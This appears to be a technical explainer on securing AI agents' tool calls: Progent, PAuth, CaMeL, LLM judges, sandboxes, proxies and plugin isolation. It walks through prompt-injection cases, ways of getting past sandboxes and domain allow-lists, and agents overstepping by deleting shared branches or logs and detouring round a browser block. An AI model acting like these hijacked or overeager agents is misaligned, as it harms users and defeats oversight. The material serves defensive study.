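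### The checkpoint between request and execution

The best time to check a tool call is after the model requests it and before it runs, when it has not yet affected anything outside the model. Surapani and colleagues list the information needed to decide whether to allow the call. The examples here are for an invented bookkeeping agent.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| People and agents in the chain | Priya in accounts, through the bookkeeping agent |
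| Operation | Send a payment |
| Target | The company's main bank account |
| Arguments | €480 to an account in the name of Northfield Printing |
| Delegated scope | Payments of up to €1,000 |
| Time and session | Two minutes after Priya's request |
| Origin of the data | The amount came from Priya, the account number from an email |

A fraudulent payment could look normal in every row but the last, because few people would recognise a wrong account number.

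The check should run outside the model, because an attacker's text can influence anything the model decides. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve published defences that trained the model or filtered its text. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In tests on coding tasks, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

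Ordinary code can block a forbidden call every time if the agent can't get around it. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) therefore lets only one component, the executor, contact outside services. When the agent proposes an email, a policy engine approves that exact request, including the recipient, attachment and session. The executor then checks that the request still matches the approval and that the approval hasn't been used before. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the executor doesn't send the email. Checking arguments isn't enough if the agent can still reach the service directly, and some dangerous tools take no arguments.

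With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, SecureClaw cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

Developers have built four main kinds of check for tool calls while an agent runs. Their guarantees hold only if every call passes through the check and the check's code has no flaws.

| Check | What goes in | What it decides | What it guarantees | What it only makes likelier |
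|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on tools and arguments | The tool name and arguments | Whether a rule permits the call | No call outside the rules runs | The rules suit the task |
| Permissions from the request | The user's request, the call and signed earlier results | Whether the request implies this exact call | Any other call needs the user's consent | A model understood the request correctly |
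| Data tracking | The origin of each value in the call | Whether data from there may go to this tool | Data with a forbidden label doesn't reach the tool | Every label is right |
| Judging model | The user's messages and the agent's calls | Whether the user authorised the action | Nothing | Dangerous calls fail |

### Rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every call against a list of rules and refuses any call that no rule permits. A rule names a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages to only one recipient. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

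In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The initial rules permit only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the account and posting. This expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. Narrowing takes effect automatically.
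4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so Progent refuses the call.
5. The agent posts the summary.

A solver, which is ordinary mathematical software, checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones didn't. The agent's permissions can't grow without approval, even if an attacker manipulates the model that writes the rules. But the solver doesn't check whether an expansion is useful or harmful. Whoever approves it has to make that distinction, for example between Alice's list and the stranger's instruction, which both arrived by email.

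On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection. Of the rule changes, 6% expanded the agent's permissions. In the main test, these expansions were all approved automatically to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% rate depended largely on GPT-4o not proposing harmful rules. With a careful human approver, no attack succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent cut the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. In the Progent team's own tests, attacks adapted to Progent succeeded only slightly more often.

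Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and found that Progent had a much larger downside. The table compares the agent with and without Progent under the benchmark's standard attack.

| Application | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% → 1.9% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% → 10.8% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Office workspace | 0% → 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |

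In the workspace, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, so it prevented none, and it halved the number of completed tasks. Protected runs also needed about 15 times as many model calls. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, against 4.2% for the standard attack. The researchers warn that this result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle.

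The language model that selects the constraints remains a weak point. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that its constrained agents resisted every adaptive attack in its tests, but that adaptive attackers succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios when a language model selected the constraints.

### Permissions derived from the user's request

A rule that permits payments of up to €1,000 would let an agent pay €999 when the user asked for €100. PAuth, the system proposed in *Beyond OAuth*, tries to permit only the operations that the request implies. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of their Citi balance to Citi from a Chase account:

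1. The user's software signs the request and sends it to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program.
3. Ordinary code works out from the program which calls that bank should expect. Chase expects one transfer, to Citi, for the Citi balance divided by four.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed message that also records which call produced the figure.
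5. The agent asks Chase to pay. Chase checks Citi's signature and accepts $100. If the agent requests $101 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

After the translation, the check doesn't use a model, so it works even if an attacker fully controls the agent. An error in the translation will usually block a legitimate call and lead to an unnecessary question. The faulty program would let a theft through only if it happened to match the thief's account number and amount.

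PAuth got its perfect score, on 100 tasks and 634 hostile calls, with requests that the researchers had reworded to be explicit. With the original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks led to a question for the user. One asked for an update to a rent payment without giving the new amount. The main tests used GPT-4.1, and three other models translated correctly on the parts they were tested on. Translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service pays this separately.

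The researchers issued the hostile calls directly, so the test didn't cover attackers who try to influence the request. Such an attack is still possible when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email. *Beyond OAuth* recommends that the agent first read the email and then submit an explicit version of the request. A hostile email could shape that version, and PAuth assumes that the user reviews every request carefully before submitting it.

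PAuth also needs many services to cooperate. Each one has to run a language model and check the others' signatures. Each also receives the whole request, so a shop may learn something the user meant only for the bank.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tracks data through an entire task. It divides the work between two models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. A planning model writes a program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't change the program's course. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin and who may read it.

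Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send a lease to the client named in yesterday's meeting notes. The program finds the notes, has the quarantined model extract the client's address, finds the lease and sends it. A hostile line in the notes can't add another step, because the planning model finished the program before the assistant opened the notes. The line could still supply a false address. But the address is labeled as coming from the notes, which outsiders can edit, and a rule on the mail tool forbids sending a confidential document to an address from such a source.

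The same rule would block the client's real address, which also comes from the notes. Blocking legitimate data in this way is the main drawback of data tracking. In tests by CaMeL's developers, the loss was small. With CaMeL, o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within the system's stated scope succeeded.

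Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models and found a much larger loss.

| CaMeL's data rules | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

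The data rules cut completed tasks nearly in half, although with only 16 different tasks the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. Few attacks succeeded even without the rules, because planning in advance already blocks most of them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the user's task never calls the tools that the attacker needs. The rules matter mainly for the other 47, and an attacker who knew the system would concentrate on those.

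Garby and colleagues built a successor called Randori, which recovers most of the lost tasks through endorsement. An endorsement is a line in the plan that lets the agent treat a specific untrusted value as trusted. The planning model writes it before the agent reads any outside data, and a reviewer can find every endorsement in the plan. Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's rules on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsements, Randori blocks this attack but also can't do the task.

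Randori's interpreter has a computer-checked proof that even a compromised planning model can't get data past the label checks, provided the plan contains no endorsements and the developer has labelled the sources and protected the tools correctly. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it. For example, if a secret determines whether a step runs, skipping the step can reveal the secret, but CaMeL updates labels only for steps that run.

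Other systems from 2026 have tried to reduce the cost of data tracking, with mixed results:

- In *SPA* (2026), turning on flow checks removed the last four successful attacks but cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%. About 53% of runs stopped at a flow check, usually because the plan passed untrusted output to a more trusted tool.
- *APPA* (2026) helps the agent find a permitted way to continue after a refusal. None of 720 attacks succeeded across three models, and the agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks. With the policies open, agents completed at least 90%, but 30% to 40% of attacks succeeded.
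- *Sightline* (2026) addresses label creep, in which one untrusted email causes the system to distrust everything the model writes afterwards. It estimates which inputs affected each call, and removed half of the unnecessary labels with a miss rate of 3.9%. Because it relies on an estimate, it gives up part of the guarantee.

Checks that use models also add delay. *SafeFlow* (2026), which checks the flow of information between agents, needed 3.7 extra model calls and 8.8 seconds for each harmful workflow.

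Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL isn't enough. One agent may handle a hostile email safely as data and then quote it in a message that a second agent's planning model reads as a trusted request. Labels can also be wrong from the start, for instance when a user pastes a stranger's text into the conversation.

SecureClaw avoids some of these problems by keeping sensitive data away from the agent. Instead of an invoice, the agent receives a reference number and a short summary. The executor inserts the real invoice when it sends an approved email. In a test of leaks through final answers and internal messages, this cut the share of cases with a leak from 94.0% to 3.2%.

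Open-ended tasks are harder for all these systems. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan during the task. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn's benchmark do, and they take 7.1 steps on average. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks because it depends on the initial plan. Progent did too, because accurate rules are harder to write for a large set of tools. The researchers compared nine defences on GPT-4o and judged none ready for real use. Better planning models may help, but CaMeL's result with GPT-5.2 suggests that strict rules still greatly reduce usefulness even with a stronger model.

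### A second model as judge

A model can evaluate tool calls that no rule covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that does this in the company's coding agent, replacing most requests for human approval. Anthropic announced a preview of the feature on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and made the feature available to all users on 10 July.

The judge doesn't check file reads, other tools that can't change anything, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. For all other calls, including shell commands and outside plugins, the judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the published tests) receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes the results of earlier calls, because an attacker may have written them, and the agent's own explanations, because they could lead the judge to a bad decision. AgenTRIM's judge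 has less protection because it reads a summary based partly on tool results.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the code. The agent also tried to delete branches on the shared server. The judge should block that attempt because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local copies.

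The judge works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter errs towards blocking, and the model reasons carefully only about the calls that the filter flags.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions let through | Data theft attempts let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The test used 10,000 real, harmless calls from Anthropic's staff and 1,000 theft attempts that the company generated. The 17% comes from only 52 real incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. All three sets were fixed, and none tests the judge against attackers who adapt to it.

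In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the judge's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

A wrong refusal does little harm, because the agent gets the reason and can try a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, a human has to step in. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a refusal in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. The figure doesn't measure how many of those refusals were correct.

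Sub-agents need an extra check because they treat the parent agent's instructions as the user's request, so everything they do can look authorised. Anthropic's judge therefore examines the task when the parent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results return to the parent.

### Human approval

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and gradually pay less attention to them. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and a careful user would accept most of them too. How often users approve harmful requests would be a better measure. Frequent prompts also lead some users to turn off permission checks entirely, which leaves them with no protection.

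Agents should therefore need human approval for only a few kinds of action, chiefly those that are hard to undo or affect outsiders, such as payments, deletions, messages to strangers and changes to live systems. Anthropic says its judge is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

An approval prompt should show the exact recipient, amount and object, taken from the request that the system will execute. The agent's own explanation of why it needs permission is unreliable because an attacker may have influenced it. The approval should apply only to that request, as it does in SecureClaw, or the agent could change the details after the user agrees.

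For other actions, a system does not have to ask the user to approve each call. It can let the agent freely make changes that the user can reverse, or have it save a draft instead of sending a message. It can also apply rules and ask only when permissions expand, as Progent does, or ask the user to approve the whole task once, as PAuth does. Of PAuth's 100 test tasks, 44 need at least three calls and 26 need at least five, so approving each call would mean checking many intermediate figures that the user never asked to see.

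### Elastic least privilege

Frequent approvals and broad permissions both result partly from setting an agent's permissions in advance. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, argue that no fixed set of permissions suits an agent that plans its own work. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a common type of broad token. The assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools, but the next task may be to repair the code, and the one after that may involve another repository.

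One proposal is for an agent to start with few permissions and borrow more for a limited time at a price. A trusted program called the issuer grants the permissions and keeps the accounts.

| Part | Meaning | For the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the agent always has, at no cost | Read issues in two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can borrow | Read and write code in 50 repositories, and propose changes |
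| Ceiling | What it can't have at any price | Delete repositories, change settings, or combine all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two |
| Lease | How long a loan can last | 60 minutes to read, 20 to write |
| Budget | What the agent can spend | 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute |

The price of the borrowed permissions is:

cost per minute = s × the sum of h × w over all borrowed permissions

Here w is the power of a permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. If the session has one of the Rule of Two's three properties, s is 1.5, and if it has two, s is 3. The issuer refuses to grant the third. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests.

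Suppose the assistant has to repair a public repository. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, while read and write access together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. An economical agent reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for six minutes at a slightly raised combined rate of 14, and returns both. It uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would use 240. Much of the saving comes from returning them early, since holding both for 12 minutes would use 144.

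In another scenario, a planted instruction tells the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant gets temporary read access to one private repository a minute, but each grant uses more of its budget than the last, until too little remains for a ninth. The owner receives one combined request for 22 more repositories, which is unusual for an assistant summarising issues. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all eight grants. It also refuses every attempt to publish, even after the grants end, because the session still counts as having seen private data. This ceiling on what the session may do prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much the assistant can read.

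The proposal includes no experiments, and Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the model. The ceiling and the budget would work even if the agent ignored the prices, as long as every credential passes through the issuer. That condition is hard to meet because plugins often hold their own tokens. A time limit also does little against theft, since copying a file takes seconds.

It is unclear whether agents would choose lower-priced permissions if they could see the prices. In the October 2026 experiment that labelled tools with their privilege costs, the labels alone helped some models but made DeepSeek-v3.2 use powerful tools more often. The experiment did not hold agents to a budget, so a price that the issuer enforces might have more effect.

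An attacker could still use up the budget to block legitimate work, or use the prices to find sensitive repositories. Some legitimate tasks, such as moving private code into a public project, would need the owner's approval or a trusted step that sanitizes the material and passes it to a separate session.

### Records that help after an incident

An investigator has to work out whether a harmful tool call came from the user, a mistaken model or an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an attacker who takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. In the log, this looks like a trusted agent doing its normal work, which delays detection. A useful log therefore has to record more than the names of the agent and the tool.

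| What to record for each call | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| The user, the agent and any sub-agents | Who started the task, and how authority passed along |
| The user's request and the session | Whether the call had anything to do with the task |
| The tool, with the plugin's version and description | Whether the plugin had changed since its approval |
| The exact arguments and target | What the agent tried to do, and to what |
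| The identity and scope of the token, but not the token itself | What else the agent could have reached |
| The origin of each important argument | Whether a stranger's text supplied the recipient |
| The decision, the rule behind it and any human approval | Why the system allowed the call, and what the approver saw |
| The time and the result | Whether the action took effect, and in what order |

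The log should also include refused calls, because a series of them may be the earliest sign of an attack. The origin of the arguments is the hardest field to fill in. A program that has access only to calls and results can't determine how the model got an account number from a stranger's email, so without data tracking an investigator has to infer it from the order of events.

The agent must not be able to change its own records. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The host should send each record to separate storage where the agent can't edit or delete anything.

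The host can record only what passes through it. The copied Postmark package added a hidden recipient after receiving the request from the host, so even a complete host log would have shown an ordinary email. An investigator could find the extra recipient only in the mail service's log, and would need an identifier shared by both logs to match the two entries.

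## Shell, browser and code-execution tools

A host can check a payment request because the call contains the recipient and the amount. A request to run a script contains only the script's text, and the effect depends on the files the script finds, the programs it starts and the servers that answer it. OWASP therefore advises against open-ended tools, such as command lines (also called shells) and tools that fetch any web address. Yet many of the most capable agents of 2026 work mainly through a shell, a browser or code they write themselves.

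### The case for a general tool

Ordinary tool calls use many tokens because the model reads the definition of every connected tool and every result passes through its context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from a document store into a customer database. The model reads the transcript once and writes it out again in the next call, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the agent writes a short program instead, the transcript goes straight from one service to the other. The agent can also look up only the tool definitions it needs, which in Anthropic's example reduces the tokens used for definitions from 150,000 to 2,000.

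Cloudflare calls the same technique "code mode". Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, argue that models write code better than they call tools because their training data contains millions of real programs but only a few contrived tool calls. They report that agents can handle more tools, and more complex ones, by writing code, but give no accuracy figures. Carey, in *Code Mode*, describes a later version for Cloudflare's own API, which has over 2,500 operations. The model has two tools, one to search the API and one to run code against it. Their definitions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if every operation had its own tool. Cloudflare's portals, which put several MCP servers behind one address, now provide a single code tool by default, according to its *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

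An outside test by AIMultiple, an analyst firm, found a smaller but still large saving. Code execution used 78.5% fewer input tokens but 2.2 times as many output tokens, because the model has to write the program. Vendors usually charge more for output tokens, so the bill would fall by a smaller percentage than the token count.

These savings are largest for an agent with a long tool list and small for a mail assistant already cut to two tools. The stronger argument for general tools is that nobody can list in advance every command needed to repair an unfamiliar program. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, reports no longer using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries do the same work more effectively.

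### The functions that come back

Suppose the owner of that mail assistant gives it one more tool, a command line on a computer with a saved mail login. The assistant can once again send, forward and delete messages, and it can also read other files and install software.

A code tool can be much narrower than a command line, which Carey accepts has a much broader attack surface. In Varda and Pai's design, the model's code has no internet access and can reach only the connected MCP servers. The program that supervises the agent holds the access tokens and forwards each call. The code can therefore only calculate and use the connected tools. Cloudflare's two-tool server, however, can still reach the whole API if the user grants every permission, because its limits come from the permissions the user selects when connecting.

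Code also makes approval harder. A user who approves a 60-line script approves every call in it, and one call inside a loop can delete a thousand records. The host should therefore check each call as the script makes it. On the other hand, a document that a script only moves from one service to another never enters the model's context, so hostile text inside it can't influence the model.

### From the tool list to the environment

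If a tool can do almost anything, its owner has to apply least functionality to what the tool can access. NIST's least-functionality control already covers network ports and services. The usual method is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits a program's access to files, networks and other processes.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the model fully follows hostile instructions in a file from a downloaded component. A well-configured sandbox limits the damage in five ways.

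| Layer | Rule | What the hijacked agent can't do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Write only to the project and a temporary folder; keep private folders unreadable | Read login keys or alter other projects | Damage this project |
| Processes | Every program the agent starts has the same limits | Escape by starting another program | Waste computing time, unless there is a cap |
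| Network | Connect only to listed sites | Send the code to the attacker's server | Send it to a listed site |
| Credentials | Keep the real keys outside the sandbox | Steal a key for later use | Use the key's permissions during the task |
| Lifetime | Delete the environment after the task | Leave a program running for the next task | Hide something in the code that the developer keeps |

A sandbox's default file settings may protect less than an owner expects. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code normally lets commands write only to the project and a temporary folder, but they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the owner blocks those files. The sandbox also protects some files inside the project, such as those that list MCP servers, because a command could otherwise add a server that runs outside the sandbox the next time the agent starts.

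The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so they also apply to programs that the agent's commands start. A rule that checks only the text of a command can't limit those programs, because a harmless-looking command may run a script that does something else. The sandbox fails if a program inside it can send commands to a powerful program outside. For example, access to Docker's control channel amounts to access to the whole machine.

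Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real credential. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential, but only in requests to sites the owner has chosen.

Limiting how long an execution environment exists adds the least overhead for short pieces of code. Cloudflare runs each piece in an isolate, a small JavaScript environment that starts in milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, and then discards it. A coding agent usually needs its files for longer than such an isolate lasts.

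A sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that without network limits an agent could send out login keys, and that without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

### Exceptions that undo a sandbox

Some ordinary tools, including Docker and most database clients, fail in Claude Code's sandbox. A developer can exempt them, but they then run with the developer's full access. For instance, Docker Compose starts programs according to a file in the project. A hijacked agent could edit that file inside the sandbox, then use Docker to run the edited instructions outside it.

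Claude Code's sandbox has other built-in exceptions. It is off by default and doesn't run directly on Windows. If it can't start on a supported system, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. The agent may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and an existing rule that permits the command also permits the retry, with no further prompt. Administrators can require the sandbox and disable unsandboxed retries. The defaults make the sandbox easier to adopt, but a company can have sandboxing on every laptop and still have agents running commands outside the sandbox.

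If access restrictions cause a program to fail, granting it access to the one folder or site it needs is safer than exempting it from the restrictions. If the program needs access to the whole machine, the owner can run it on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable.

### Controlling outbound connections

A sandbox normally controls the network by sending all traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. In Claude Code, it works like this:

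1. The sandbox removes the command's direct route to the network and leaves only a connection to the proxy, which runs outside.
2. The command asks the proxy to connect to a named site, such as a package registry.
3. The proxy looks for the name in its lists of permitted and forbidden sites. The permitted list starts empty. If a site is on neither list, the proxy refuses the connection, or the user or a second model decides.
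4. The proxy looks up the site's network address and refuses names that lead only to the local machine or to a cloud metadata service.
5. The proxy connects and relays the encrypted traffic, normally without reading it.

Programs that don't use the proxy can't connect at all. This is why database clients fail, but it also prevents a hostile program from bypassing the proxy by connecting directly.

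Even if a proxy limits an agent to a list of permitted sites, the agent could leak data through one that accepts uploads. For example, if the list includes github.com because the project's components are there, a hijacked agent could upload the company's source code to an attacker's repository. The proxy would handle this as an encrypted connection to github.com, just as it does a download. Anthropic warns about this case, and also warns that a program may be able to give the proxy a permitted name and reach a different site, because the proxy relies on the name the program supplies.

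Broad domain lists are common because they are convenient. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made list of about 70 domains for Codex, including GitHub, GitLab and the main package registries, all of which let account holders publish files. The alternatives give more protection but take more work.

| Control | Does it stop an upload to the attacker's repository? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
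| List of permitted sites | No, if the site is on the list | Needs little work, but the proxy can't tell accounts apart |
| Read-only requests | Usually | Breaks some downloads, and data can still leave in a requested address |
| List of permitted pages and request types | Yes, if the list covers only the company's repositories | The proxy has to decrypt the traffic |
| A separate proxy for each service | Yes, if it checks the destination | Somebody has to build and maintain each one |
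| Internal copies of components | Yes, if the agent can reach nothing else | Staff have to update the copies |

OpenAI lets users restrict Codex's cloud tasks to read-only web requests. Strict enforcement can block legitimate downloads, because Git, the program developers use to share code, normally sends a "write" type of request even when fetching code over the web. Read-only requests can still carry data hidden in the requested address, but this is a problem mainly if the attacker can see the permitted site's request logs.

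The filtering proxy that the NSA recommends should permit only specific addresses and access methods. Both are encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request to check them, which makes the proxy itself worth attacking.

Anthropic uses a service-specific proxy for the cloud version of Claude Code. The sandbox holds only a limited credential for Git. The proxy checks that the agent is uploading to the branch set for the task, then adds the real GitHub token. This stops uploads to a stranger's repository, but if the task's own repository is public, anything the agent uploads there is public too.

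Varda and Pai object to network filtering altogether. They argue that the supervisor may have difficulty identifying which traffic an API needs, and that the model has to write code without being told what the filter will block. They think it is clearer to give the code a fixed set of functions and no network access. They are right about an agent that works with a few known services, but a coding agent that has to download components from sites nobody listed beforehand still needs a filter.

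A system can also limit internet access to the stage that needs it. Codex's cloud tasks run their set-up scripts with full internet access, and by default the connection closes before the agent starts work. The agent can then use the components the scripts installed but cannot send anything out. An infected component would still have an open connection during set-up.

According to OpenAI (2026), when its own staff use Codex, the tool may contact expected sites, can't contact certain others and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Pastebin, where anyone can post text, is blocked. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so a search doesn't send a request to a site that an attacker may run.

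### Isolating plugin processes

A sandbox around the command line does not restrict plugins. In Claude Code, MCP servers on the user's machine run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, as do some helper programs.

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the source code of 2,562 MCP servers from the MCP Market directory for calls to four kinds of resource.

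| Resource | Example | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Contacting a website | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | Starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | Reading or writing a document | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | Sharing memory with another program | 25 | 1% |

These figures show what the code can do. The study didn't compare each server's calls with its purpose, so some of the access may be necessary, as network access is for a weather plugin. Still, nearly half of the servers can start other programs, which makes them almost as hard to restrict with a list of allowed tools as a command line is.

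The study also concludes that less popular plugins are riskier, because those with ten or fewer GitHub stars account for 1,837 "API calls". But the totals in that breakdown add up to 2,562, the number of servers, so they must count servers, not calls. The 1,837 figure therefore shows only that most servers in the sample have few stars. The least popular servers are in fact less likely to use system resources. 45% of them do, compared with 43 of the 47 servers (91%) that have between 1,001 and 10,000 stars, though this may only mean that popular plugins do more.

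The scanner found no network calls in 1,124 servers and no file access in 1,949, so many plugins could probably run without network access or without file access. However, Li and colleagues did not scan third-party components, and a plugin may connect through one of those. An owner can check by testing whether the plugin still works with the network switched off.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes ways to isolate plugins. The same sandbox software can enclose all of Claude Code, including its MCP servers, or just one server. Containers and virtual machines (complete simulated computers) can also enclose Claude Code and its servers together.

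Separate sandboxes are better than a shared one, because a shared sandbox has to permit everything that any plugin in it needs. Suppose one plugin reads a folder of contracts and another contacts a translation website. In a shared sandbox, the translation plugin can read the contracts and send them out. Separate sandboxes prevent the plugin's code from doing this, although the model can still pass text between the plugins. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data.

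The NSA asks that the operating system enforce separate limits on each tool's process, and that owners block each MCP server from files and internal networks it doesn't need. These restrictions would have hampered the infected Postman package but not the copied Postmark plugin, which leaked mail through the service it was supposed to use.

### Browser agents and ceLLMate

Browsers are harder to restrict because the same action can have different effects. A click may open a message or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. The browser is also usually logged in to many of the user's accounts.

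Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) show in *CELLMATE* how easily an agent can get round a limit on its browser tools. When they stopped a browser agent from going directly to the website Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, because a website receives the same request to place an order whichever button or link led to it.

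Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for less than $50:

1. Amazon publishes a map that gives each important type of request a name, such as "view cart" or "place order". (The researchers propose this, and wrote their own partial map for the example.)
2. Amazon or another trusted party writes policies for these actions, including one that permits orders up to a set amount.
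3. Before the agent opens any page, a language model reads the user's request and selects the fewest policies that cover it. Web pages can't influence this choice.
4. The user confirms the policies and the $50 limit.
5. A browser extension checks every request and refuses those that the policies don't permit.

A spending limit alone would let the agent place two orders for $49 each, so ceLLMate can also count requests and permit only one order.

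The ceLLMate paper tested its filter on GitLab, a site for sharing code, where the user's tasks were to comment on an issue or upvote it. To imitate an agent under an attacker's full control, the test used 12 scripts that went straight for goals such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key. The filter blocked all 12. Every attack needed an action that the policies forbade, so the test confirms that the filter enforces its policies but doesn't estimate how many real attacks it would stop. A hijacked agent with permission to comment could still post private information in a comment.

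Protection also depends on choosing the right policies. Three leading models of 2025 chose exactly the right set for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. Only 32 shopping tasks also needed a value, such as a price limit, and the models got everything right on 81% to 97% of those. Some errors gave the agent too much access and others too little.

ceLLMate added between 7.25% and 15% to the time that a series of GitLab pages took to load, depending on the size of the map. In the slowest case, the time rose from 13.9 to 16.0 seconds. It used about 25 MB of memory. An agent normally spends more time waiting for its model than for pages, so users would barely notice the delay.

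The bigger drawback is the work the system requires from websites. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab map by hand, covering 51 operations, and a site has to update its map when the site changes. If the map leaves out an operation, the agent has only the protection it had before. The system also doesn't cover WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates.

The best-known figure for coding agents comes from Anthropic, which reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This measures convenience and doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

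### Testing the boundary and adding a second

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments, Reuters reported in December. Owners should therefore test a sandbox before relying on it, and put a second barrier around anything they can't risk losing.

A basic test is to ask the agent to write a file outside the project, read a protected file and contact an unlisted site. All three attempts should fail. In Claude Code, the agent itself has to run the test commands, because commands a person types usually run outside the sandbox. The owner should repeat the test after updates and after adding exceptions.

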